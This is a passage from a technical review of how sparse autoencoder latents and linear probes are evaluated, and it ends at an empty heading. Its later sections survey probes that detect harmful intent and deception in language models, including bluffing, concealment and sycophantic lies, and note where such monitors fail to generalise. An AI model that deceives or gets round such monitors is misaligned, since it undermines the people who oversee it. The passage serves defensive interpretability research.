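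A single direction can also dominate the loss. Language models often produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. Write $w$ for that component's share of the variance and $U$ for the share of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. Then

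$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{first}} + (1 - w)\,U_{\text{rest}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad U_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{U_{\text{total}}}{1 - w}$$

when the SAE reproduces the first component almost perfectly, as theirs did. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component, nearly 900 times the share that the usual score reports as unexplained.

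The same dominant direction distorts judgements about which latents matter. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the language model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The dominant direction has no unique sparse decomposition, so each training run rebuilds it from a different group of latents.

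Their remedy is to subtract the first component before training and add it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, and it improved reconstruction of the remaining variance. But with probes on 20 latents, average classification accuracy over four sentiment, topic and emotion datasets changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

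Massive activations do not explain the results of the main probing comparisons, because they hardly affect the Gemma Scope SAEs. The unexplained share outside the first component is only a few per cent larger than the total unexplained share in these SAEs, but about twice as large as the total in Gemma Scope 2.

Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 study by Saraswatula and Klindt in which whitening the activations before training improved sparse probing but made the reconstructions less faithful. Whitening rescales activations so that every direction has the same variance, so the training loss no longer gives more weight to directions that vary a lot. The result would make sense if that extra weight had kept useful concepts out of the learned features, although the benefit may depend on the task.

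### SAEs tested on known concepts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right directions. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random concept directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. They then measured the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest dictionary direction, where 1 is a perfect match.

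In the easier of two settings, all concepts were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 concepts had a match above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the concepts, so the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features per token left less room for alternative solutions.

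In the second setting, concept frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The formula $p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2$ is consistent with this, since a latent for a very rare concept hardly lowers the average loss. Many properties that interest safety researchers, such as requests for help with a weapon, are presumably rare in the text used to train SAEs.

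The percentages may not carry over to real models. In a space with 100 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, so when 20 concepts of strength around 1 are active, the combined interference on any one of them is around 0.4. By the same rough calculation, 160 active concepts in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would produce interference of about 0.26. Korznikov and colleagues expect that correlations between concepts, which they left out, would make recovery harder.

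Training settings probably matter too. On SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated and nested concepts, Korznikov and colleagues report average matches of 0.31 to 0.50 for the three weaker designs and 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs of five designs on the same benchmark with its recommended settings, and nearly all scored between 0.56 and 0.79. The two papers define a match differently, so their results are not strictly comparable, but these results give little reason to treat recovery below 10% as typical.

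### Partly random SAEs

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues used random controls instead. If a score is evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful directions, an SAE that could not learn them should score much lower. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and restricted some of them in one of three ways:

- A random dictionary had directions that stayed fixed throughout training, while the encoder learned as usual.
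- A nearly fixed dictionary started out random, and each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- A random encoder stayed fixed, while the activation thresholds and the dictionary learned as usual.

The best control on each measure scored close to the trained SAE, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The interpretability score measures how accurately a description of a latent predicts which texts activate it. The editing test swaps latent values between words, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as the city's language.

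No single control matched the trained SAE on every measure. The table shows average results over three training runs with BatchTopK SAEs. The probing columns give accuracy, and random guessing would score 0.5.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probe on 1 latent | Probe on 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random dictionary | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
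| Nearly fixed dictionary | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The random dictionary did best among the controls at probing and worst at editing. Its good probing result is less surprising because an SAE probe uses the latents, not the dictionary, and that SAE's encoder was trained normally with the random dictionary as its target. The random directions in this row also came from a distribution that matched the covariance of real activations, so they carried some information about those activations.

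For probing, the random encoder is the stricter control. With one latent, it still achieved about 60% of the trained SAE's margin over guessing, and between 70% and 80% on a later layer and on Llama 3 8B. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to the number of latents, since some of the tens of thousands will correlate with almost any label by chance. A probe that picks the best latent will find those. A one-latent accuracy of 0.64 is therefore poor evidence that the latent represents the concept.

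The near tie on editing is weaker evidence than it appears, because the nearly fixed dictionary still had plenty of room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues describe its adjustments as tiny, but each direction only had to keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows a turn of 37 degrees. A direction that starts out perpendicular to a concept can then reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, while two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a cosine of about 0.31 with the concept, the editing score fell to 0.68. The wholly random dictionary scored only 0.55.

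Training did help overall. Across the models, layers and designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons can't rule out an effect of training. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, so the high average of 0.87 depended on training the encoder.

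The controls are good evidence against the common argument that an SAE must have found the model's own concepts because it scores well on the standard measures. As Korznikov and colleagues say, the controls do not establish that trained SAEs have failed to find any of those concepts. The researchers recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the same three controls and report the gap between the SAE and the controls on each measure.

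### Random language models

A different control randomises the language model and trains the SAE normally. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with open Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A model with random weights has learned nothing about language, so its activations should contain no learned concepts for an SAE to find.

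Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored descriptions of them in a similar way. In many settings, the scores for random models were close to those for trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Explained variance was often similar too. As a check, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's usual input vector, and the scores fell to near chance.

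The latents of random and trained models differed more than their scores did. Latents in random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they were tracking more abstract properties. A latent that responds only to the word "bomb" is very easy to describe, and a random model can produce one because the same word always enters it as the same vector. Such a latent would be a poor detector of harmful intent, since people also ask about bath bombs and the history of war.

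Heap and colleagues' result concerns the average description score, which counts a latent that detects a word as much as one that tracks something the model has computed. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. The average score does not show how often an SAE's describable latents are abstract, which would be more useful to know.

Smith and colleagues describe another way to inflate this average. Suppose nearly all of an SAE's latents detect particular word pairs, while a small group of uninterpretable latents, active on most tokens, does all the reconstruction and does it well. The average description score would still be excellent, because each latent counts equally. Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting latents by how often they are active, so that the score reflects the latents a person would see on an ordinary prompt.

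### Proxy scores and practical scores

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) call good reconstruction at a given sparsity necessary but not sufficient, and give an extreme example of how scoring SAEs on reconstruction can mislead. An SAE with unlimited latents could use a separate latent for each activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1, but it would be a lookup table and explain nothing.

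SAEBench scores SAEs on eight measures, including sparse probing, editing, unlearning and how well the SAE separates related concepts. Karvonen and colleagues applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that gains on proxy measures did not reliably lead to better practical performance. The clearest case was Matryoshka SAEs, which reconstructed slightly worse than other designs but did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of sparsity. Their lead on separating concepts also grew with the size of the SAE.

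Chanin has since recommended dropping two of those five measures. One trains a classifier on biased data and checks whether removing a few latents removes the bias. The other checks whether removing the latents for one class leaves classifiers for other classes unharmed. Chanin tested both on synthetic data and on SAEs at successive stages of training. At their standard settings, the bias-removal test ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, below 11 of 35 trained ones, and the class-removal test had essentially no correlation with the quality of the dictionary. With 50 or more latents removed, class-removal scores fell as training went on. The case for Matryoshka SAEs now depends more on the other three measures, which include sparse probing and editing.

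Sparse probing was more reliable. With probes on 16 latents, its rank correlation with the dictionary's true quality was above 0.8 on synthetic labels that combined two or three concepts. The version based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues was the most reliable measure in the audit, but it distinguished poorly between variants of the same design. On simple synthetic labels, accuracy was above 0.99 for nearly every SAE, even though their dictionaries differed considerably in quality.

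The audit also affects how to interpret the random controls. For the older version of sparse probing, which uses one latent and five datasets, Chanin estimates that two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The main gap between trained and partly random SAEs is smaller, at 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but a modest real advantage would still be hard to detect with a measure this coarse.

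Reconstruction error had much less of this noise, and it distinguished between SAEs more clearly and consistently during training than any other measure in the audit. That may help explain why researchers kept optimising it, since a small improvement in reconstruction is visible immediately, while an equally small improvement in usefulness can be hidden by the variation between training runs.

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks, but kept those tasks to cover a wider range of abilities. A new SAE design can therefore score highest among SAEs on sparse probing and still be a worse choice than a linear probe on the raw activations.

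## How latents are chosen for a task, and how the choice goes wrong

An SAE can contain a good latent for a concept and still produce a bad probe, because someone has to find that latent among tens or hundreds of thousands of others. The usual selection methods rely entirely on the training labels, so they favour any latent that correlates with those labels, whatever the reason.

### Ranking the latents

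Kantamneni and colleagues score each latent by the absolute difference between its mean values on positive and negative training texts, then fit a logistic regression on the $k$ highest-scoring latents. The regression's penalty on weight size can set some weights to zero, so the probe may use fewer than $k$ latents.

The score depends on how large a latent's values are, as well as on how well it separates the classes. Suppose latent A is 10 on 30% of the positive texts and 0 on all other texts, while latent B is 1 on every positive text and 0 on every negative one. Latent A scores 3 and latent B scores 1, so A ranks higher, even though its AUROC is 0.65 and B's is 1. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026), which uses SAE latents to find properties that distinguish two classes of text, avoids this by first dividing each latent's values by their standard deviation.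 With classes of equal size, A then scores 0.84 and B scores 2.

Mean difference also scores each latent separately. If ten latents respond to much the same words, they can fill ten of the 16 places in a probe, and a latent that helps only in combination with another gets no credit for it. The main alternative considers all the latents together, by fitting a single logistic regression that minimises

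$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_j (b + w \cdot z_j)}\right) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{W} |w_i| ,$$

where $n$ is the number of training texts, $W$ is the number of latents, $z_j$ holds the latent values on text $j$, $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and bias, and $y_j$ is 1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones. The second term is an L1 penalty, the same kind that makes the original SAEs sparse. Raising $\alpha$ sets more of the weights to exactly zero.

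In the harmful-intent study, Smith and colleagues adjusted the L1 penalty until roughly $k$ weights were left, then fitted a new regression without a penalty to the surviving latents. The results were generally similar to those from mean difference, as Gurnee and colleagues had found for neurons. But when two latents contain nearly the same information, a small change in the data can decide which of them keeps its weight in L1 regression. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* describes the weights as biased and sensitive to the number of latents, and ranks each latent by its median position across several fits.

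### Selection by chance

With enough candidates, some irrelevant latents will match the labels by luck. Take a latent that has nothing to do with the label. Its correlation with the label over $n$ training texts is rarely exactly zero, and typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. If there are $W$ such latents, all independent and with roughly Gaussian values, the largest of their correlations is about

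$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln W}{n}} .$$

The table gives this value for three dictionary sizes. The last row uses the number of training examples in the harmful-intent study.

| Training texts | 16,384 latents | 131,072 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 1,024 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 4,046 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With 100 texts in two equal classes, a correlation of 0.49 corresponds to a training AUROC of about 0.78, but the latent would do no better than guessing on new texts. With 1,024 texts, the highest training AUROC a latent reaches by chance is only about 0.59.

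Chance correlations do more harm when the relevant latent predicts the label imperfectly. Suppose one latent has a true correlation of 0.3 with the label. With 100 training texts, about 350 of 131,072 irrelevant latents would have a correlation at least that large by chance, so the relevant one could easily miss the top 16. With 1,024 texts, essentially no irrelevant latents would reach that correlation. With only ten positive and ten negative texts, one or two irrelevant latents should separate the classes perfectly by chance.

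These figures are idealised, and real latents differ from the assumptions in several ways. The most important difference is that real latents are nearly always zero. In an SAE with an L0 of 114, the last tokens of 100 texts activate at most about 11,400 different latents, and fewer in practice because some are active on several texts. At least 91% of a dictionary of 131,072 latents is therefore inactive on the whole training set and cannot be selected. A latent that is active on only one of the 100 texts cannot have a correlation above about 0.1. Real latents also tend to be active together, which further reduces the number of independent candidates. But the formula depends only weakly on that number, so using 11,400 latents instead of 131,072 lowers the largest chance correlation at 100 texts only from 0.49 to 0.43.

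Two other factors make it more likely that a latent is chosen by luck. A single text with an extremely large latent value can greatly shift the raw mean difference, and taking the maximum over all tokens of a prompt, as Smith and colleagues mostly did, gives every latent many more chances to be active.

Some latents are active on so many tokens that they are candidates in almost any dataset. Smith and colleagues found such latents in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, active on more than about a tenth of tokens and often hard to interpret. The sparsity penalty in a JumpReLU SAE does little to prevent them. If latent $i$ is active on a share $\omega_i$ of tokens, the average penalty is $\lambda \sum_i \omega_i$, so one latent active on 10% of tokens costs as much as ten latents active on 1% each. The team tried the penalty

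$$\lambda \sum_i \omega_i \left(1 + \frac{\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

instead. With $\omega_0 = 0.01$, the one frequent latent costs $1.1\lambda$ and the ten rarer ones cost $0.2\lambda$ altogether. This removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse, but the team was unsure whether the resulting SAEs were better overall. If a frequent latent stands for something the model really does use all the time, splitting it up could make the SAE less faithful.

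Selecting latents that correlate with the label only by chance could plausibly explain why SAE probes struggle when labelled data are scarce, but it cannot explain the harmful-intent result. With 4,046 training examples, the largest chance correlation is tiny, and a probe built on such latents would have failed on new prompts from the same collections. The sparse probes were nearly perfect on those prompts and did worse only on prompts unlike the training data.

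### What made the probes better

Before their main comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes with many values of $k$ on every Gemma Scope SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and averaged the test AUROC over all 113 datasets.

On almost every dataset, AUROC kept rising as the researchers increased $k$ from 1 to 512. On a few datasets it jumped suddenly at some value of $k$, as one would expect if a crucial latent had just entered the probe, but on most it rose fairly smoothly. The smooth rise suggests that latents well below the top of the ranking still add useful information. It also indicates that the extra latents did little harm, which makes sense because the regression can give unhelpful ones a weight of zero.

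SAEs with a higher L0 also produced better probes. This fits the cut-offs in the training loss, since a weaker sparsity penalty lets weaker concepts activate their latents. The researchers then used the highest available L0 at each of their three widths.

When Kantamneni and colleagues averaged over everything else, narrower SAEs did only slightly better than wider ones. Going from 16,384 latents to 1,048,576 raises the largest chance correlation by only about a fifth, so a wide SAE is only slightly more prone to chance selection. The averages also give little sign that wider SAEs benefit from having more precise latents.

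When the researchers compared eight SAE designs, results at a single L0 were noisy, so they used each design's best average score across L0 values. Even then, the scores of 16-latent probes varied by considerably more than the slight gain from newer designs.

### Patterns that more data does not remove

A large training set rules out latents that match the labels by chance, but not latents that track a real quirk of the dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the second kind by training a separate probe on each of the 128 highest-ranked latents for each dataset, then having GPT-4o describe the latent whose probe performed best. Most of these latents were either relevant to the task or visibly spurious.

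On the task of recognising headlines from Barack Obama's presidency, the best latent had an AUROC of 0.78, and its description was about strings of numbers. On a task about whether a question concerns causes, the best latent responded to questions that begin with "Why?" and scored 0.95. That may be a good cue in this dataset, but it would miss causal questions worded differently.

One latent ranked first on four datasets, with AUROCs between 0.99 and 1. According to its description, it responded to mathematical and programming notation, but the researchers concluded that it was separating texts by length. Length is presumably the right answer on one of the four tasks, which is to tell short moral scenarios from long ones. The other three are about the topic of a news story. A linear probe could use length on those tasks too, so the latent doesn't explain why SAE probes do worse than linear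 ones.

### Letting someone inspect the latents

A person might be able to separate relevant latents from spurious ones when labels cannot. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argues that SAEs should have been tested in such cases, because merely limiting the number of latents makes no use of what anyone understands about them. He considers it a fair test to let people use that understanding to approve or reject latents.

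Marks had worked on an earlier method of this kind called SHIFT. As *SHIFT Relies on Token-Level Features to De-bias Bias in Bios* describes it, the method starts with an ordinary classifier and finds the latents that most affect its accuracy. A person inspects each of these latents, and the researchers switch off those the person considers irrelevant to the task. They can then train the classifier a little further. The first test used professional biographies in which gender was a misleading clue to profession. SHIFT removed much of the classifier's reliance on gender without gender labels, but Marks acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words also does well on this task, so the problem was easier than it had seemed.

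Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on SAE probes, using language models instead of a person. They chose three tasks on which SAE probes did badly when the test inputs changed: spotting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, judging logical entailment, and deciding whether a historical figure was a politician. For each task, they searched an SAE with 131,072 latents and took the eight with the largest mean difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described these latents, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance. They told o1 to rank latents lower if they looked spurious given the change in the inputs. They then trained probes on the top-ranked latent, the top two, and so on up to all eight. If spurious latents were the problem, a probe without them should have done better on the changed inputs.

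Pruning from eight latents to the top-ranked one raised OOD AUROC by 0.024 on the "living room" task and 0.052 on the entailment task. On the politician task, AUROC apparently fell by 0.077. The paper's main text reports an increase of that size, but the conclusion there is that the task needs all eight latents, and the appendix describes pruning as a failure on this task, so "increases" looks like a mistake.

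Pruning recovered little of what the probes had lost. On the "living room" task, the top-ranked latent had an AUROC of about 1 on familiar sentences and 0.64 on the changed ones, which were in French. The pruned probe used only that latent, so pruning had raised the score on the French sentences from roughly 0.62 to 0.64. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that spurious latents were not the main reason SAE probes generalised badly.

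That conclusion is reasonable for these three tasks, but the experiment was a weak version of the test Marks had in mind. The language model could only remove latents from a list of eight already selected using the labels. If spurious latents had pushed better ones out of the top eight, pruning could not bring them back. Yoo and Skapars had more success on one deception scenario when they gave a language model a wider choice of principal components. In a stronger test of SAEs, a person or a model would screen several hundred latents before the probe is limited to a few.

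The ranking itself was also unreliable. The table shows the eight latents for the "living room" task in the order that o1 put them.

| Rank | Description, shortened | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Indoor settings and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 4 | Parts of a house, such as the basement | 0.75 | 0.62 |
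| 5 | Places and attractions in travel writing | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 7 | Technical terms from computing and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 8 | Scientific experiments and laboratory equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The latent ranked last did best on the changed inputs, but its lead over the first-ranked latent is far too small to be meaningful with 300 test examples. Kantamneni and colleagues say that the ranking roughly follows OOD performance. That is true of the first seven latents, whose rank correlation with OOD AUROC is 0.75, but including the eighth reduces it to 0.17. The researchers suggest that the descriptions may need more work, or that the test set has a quirk that the laboratory latent happens to pick up.

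### Wrong descriptions

Filtering latents by their descriptions relies on those descriptions being accurate. In the same study, the best latent for recognising places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, so it evidently responded to something Italian, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Many of the texts that activated it most strongly were probably lists of authors with Italian surnames, and the language model's description probably reflected the authors but not the surnames. A judge who saw only the description would have discarded an almost perfect latent for the task.

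Another latent separated clickbait headlines from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.967. GPT-4o described it as responding to events, activities or items in particular places, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet connected it with travel and tourism (fifth in the table above). Neither description would lead anyone to choose it for detecting clickbait. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, the best latent was described as being about statistics and measurements, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation.

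Such errors are easy to make because the describing model works from a sample of general text, while the probe uses the latent on one dataset and often on one token. Several descriptions can fit the sample equally well but lead to different predictions about the dataset. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes that a latent's description, the inputs that activate it and its effect on the model's output can all be inconsistent with one another. In steering, the effect on the output matters most, and Wang and colleagues (*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*) choose latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's next-token predictions.

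The most direct way to check a probe's latent is to read the training texts on which it is active, alongside similar texts on which it is not. On the Italian task, a list of Italian place names would have exposed the mistake immediately. This takes more effort than reading a ready-made description, but it is manageable for a probe with only 16 latents.

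## Concepts that are spread over many latents

Every method of choosing latents assumes that a few good ones exist, which may not be true for a label such as "harmful intent". The label can cover poison recipes, phishing emails and threats, and a language model could handle all of these without a single internal concept that fits them all. Smith and colleagues suggest that their linear probe may have found a direction that mixes very many concepts. A probe on five latents could not reproduce such a direction, even if every latent were perfect.

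### Fifty weak signals

Suppose that 50 independent signals, such as mentions of weapons or requests for secrecy, each average 0.4 higher in harmful prompts than in harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A perfect SAE has one latent for each signal, and a probe adds up $k$ of these latents.

The sum is on average $0.4k$ higher for a harmful prompt. Since the signals are independent, the difference between the sums for one harmful and one harmless prompt has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2k}$. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

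$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.4\,k}{\sqrt{2k}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.4\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

| Signals used | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

A linear probe can use all 50 signals if it has enough labelled examples to estimate their weights. A sparse probe limited to five of them does much worse. A better SAE would not help, because the SAE in this example is already perfect.

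The example assumes that the signals are independent, equally strong and normally distributed. Real latents are mostly zero, so they aren't normally distributed, but correlation probably matters more. If every pair of signals had a correlation of 0.1 within each class, the AUROC for all 50 together would be only about 0.79. Equal strength is also unrealistic. If signal $i$ separates the classes by $d_i$ standard deviations and the probe weights independent signals optimally, the AUROC is $\Phi\big(\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}\,/\sqrt{2}\big)$. One strong signal with $d = 2.5$ gives an AUROC of 0.96 alone, and adding the 50 weak ones raises this to 0.996.

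The harmful-intent results look more like this uneven case, because five latents closed most of the gap to the linear probe, and five out of 50 equally weak signals could not have done that.

Weak signals alone do not explain why the sparse probes fell behind only on unfamiliar prompts. In the example, a five-signal probe does equally badly on familiar and unfamiliar prompts, but the real probes on about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar ones. The explanation needs another assumption, for example that all the signals weaken on unfamiliar prompts. Suppose each signal separates the classes by 1 standard deviation on familiar prompts and by 0.5 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on 20 signals then falls from 0.999 to 0.94, while a probe on 100 signals stays above 0.999. Smith and colleagues did not measure whether anything like this happened.

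### One latent or several

Some results suggest that a single latent often doesn't capture a whole concept. Karvonen and colleagues found that, for SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, the advantage of SAE probes over a principal components baseline grew substantially as $k$ rose from 1 to 5. They suggest that SAEs may be particularly good at capturing concepts that need several latents.

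Whether a concept has its own latent also depends on the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports the accuracy of one-latent probes on eight datasets, using GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes. Accuracy varied with size in a complex way that differed between datasets, so training a larger SAE is not a reliable way to get a latent for a particular concept.

Combining latents doesn't always recover the information a linear classifier can use. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), which used images, a linear classifier on the original representation had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.998. The best combinations of latents scored 0.897 with a TopK SAE and 0.752 with a ReLU SAE. These scores somewhat overstate the gap, because the methods did not have equal supervision and the classifier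 was scored on its training images.

### Whose concept of harm

What counts as harmful intent also depends on rules that people choose. Smith and colleagues counted a request in their out-of-distribution set as harmless if it asked for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous prompt, or asked the model to repeat the prompt in capitals. These rules are reasonable, but the model's representation of danger may not follow them.

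In the LessWrong discussion of the study by Smith and colleagues, a commenter imagined a model that uses a concept called "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmark defines it. If the SAE learns schmarmful intent, a sparse probe will rely on a slightly wrong concept, so there is no longer any reason to expect it to generalise better than a dense probe.

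Even a small mismatch could matter on this task. Suppose both concepts are normally distributed and the benchmark labels the top half of its own scale as harmful. A latent that perfectly matched schmarmful intent would then have an AUROC of about 0.987. It would misrank about 13 in every thousand pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, while the linear probe in the harmful-intent study misranks about one.

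The commenter argued that interpretability researchers should care about the model's version of the concept. On this view, a better test would be to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt, because the result would not depend on the labellers' opinion of harm. As evidence against blaming the labels, Smith and colleagues point out that if harmful intent were so subjective, it would be surprising for a linear probe to generalise so well to prompts from other datasets.

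### What the failure counts against

Smith and colleagues treat the result as evidence against SAEs as a practical tool. They wanted SAEs to isolate concepts that matter for safety, but on this task a linear probe found a useful direction while the SAEs did not provide the needed concepts. Neel Nanda, a co-author, defended this view in an exchange on X. He would have been happy if SAE probes had done slightly worse than linear probes, but he thought the gap was large enough to mean that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. In his view, either harmful intent was not a true concept in the model or the SAEs were not good enough.

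Marks, who took part in the exchange and copied it to LessWrong, thinks the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts from a reasonable vocabulary. That hypothesis isn't fundamentally about SAEs, or even neural networks, and he considered the arguments for it fairly weak. He expects that even a perfect SAE, with understandable latents and nothing missing, might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones.

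Marks still found the negative results valuable. He argues that when a method that requires no interpretation beats SAEs, people should conclude that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than they thought. He counts a linear probe as such a method if people use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction. Poor reconstruction and unclear latents, by contrast, are problems with SAEs in particular.

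In the 50-signal example, a five-latent probe scores only 0.74 even though the SAE is perfect. This supports both Marks's argument and Smith and colleagues' later doubt that even an ideal SAE should beat simple baselines.

But some of their results count against the SAEs themselves. Probes on the reconstructions, which use every latent, also lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, so limiting the number of latents cannot fully explain the result. Marks's objection applies best to the comparison between sparse and dense probes.

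### Several kinds of deception

Deception is a useful test of how much a single concept can vary, because people have already divided it into types. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on pairs of prompts that contained the same factual statement, with an instruction to be honest in one and deceptive in the other. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would learn the intention to deceive and not whether the statement was true.

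The baseline prompts told the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. The researchers also had a language model write prompts for 16 types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery. It wrote other prompts that varied the wording without targeting a type. In a sweep of 2,000 probes for Gemma 2 9B IT, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. The layer, the factual statements and the choice of tokens each explained less than 3%. The table gives the average AUROC on ten deception datasets.

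| Probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.689 | |
| One probe for all ten datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The 0.108 gain is probably an overestimate, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best type-specific probe for each dataset after seeing the test scores, and some of those probes will have scored best by luck. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the gain. When they chose a probe using half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On synthetic data with known types of deception, where the choice of probe did not depend on test scores, the matching probe beat the baseline for 12 of the 16 types.

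Matching helped much more on some datasets than on others. A probe trained on giving convenient answers raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697 on lies told under pressure about facts the model knows. The best matched probe scored 0.985 on a game in which the model has to convince the user of something false, but the baseline already scored 0.984. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and build probes for those.

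The experiment used dense probes, so it does not test SAEs directly. But if one direction in the full activation cannot cover every kind of deception, a single latent is unlikely to do so. A small group of latents might, because the 16 types overlapped considerably. Natarajan and colleagues grouped the type-specific probes into four clusters by how strongly their scores correlated. In the tightest cluster, which included evasion, forgery and white lies, the average correlation was 0.85. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses SAEs to look for a similar structure in refusals, separating latents shared across categories of refusal from those specific to one category.

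A general direction may exist even when transfer between types is poor. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe worked well on the other kinds, but the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. They did equally badly on statements made after an instruction to be dishonest, partly because Ying and colleagues counted true statements there as lies, on the grounds that they violated the user's expectations.

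A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has truth directions of varying generality, and that training on one domain can miss the general ones. This affects how to interpret Natarajan and colleagues' gain of 0.032. Their universal probe was the best of several dozen, each trained on one pair of instructions, so its performance does not show how well a probe trained on many kinds of deception at once could do.

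Joint training may not help with kinds of deception that are missing from the training data. Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on new examples from the same domains. Moustafa and colleagues tested on different kinds of lies. Of their five training sets, a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best, and it was the worst at the earlier of the two layers they tried.

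Other evidence suggests more overlap. *Rift* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.821 for probes tested on a different model family and a different format from those they were trained on. One format was role-playing and the other was a bluffing game. A probe trained only on English lies separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. However, changing the language alters a lie's wording more than its type, so the cross-language result does not contradict the differences that Natarajan and colleagues found.

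### Whether using fewer directions helps

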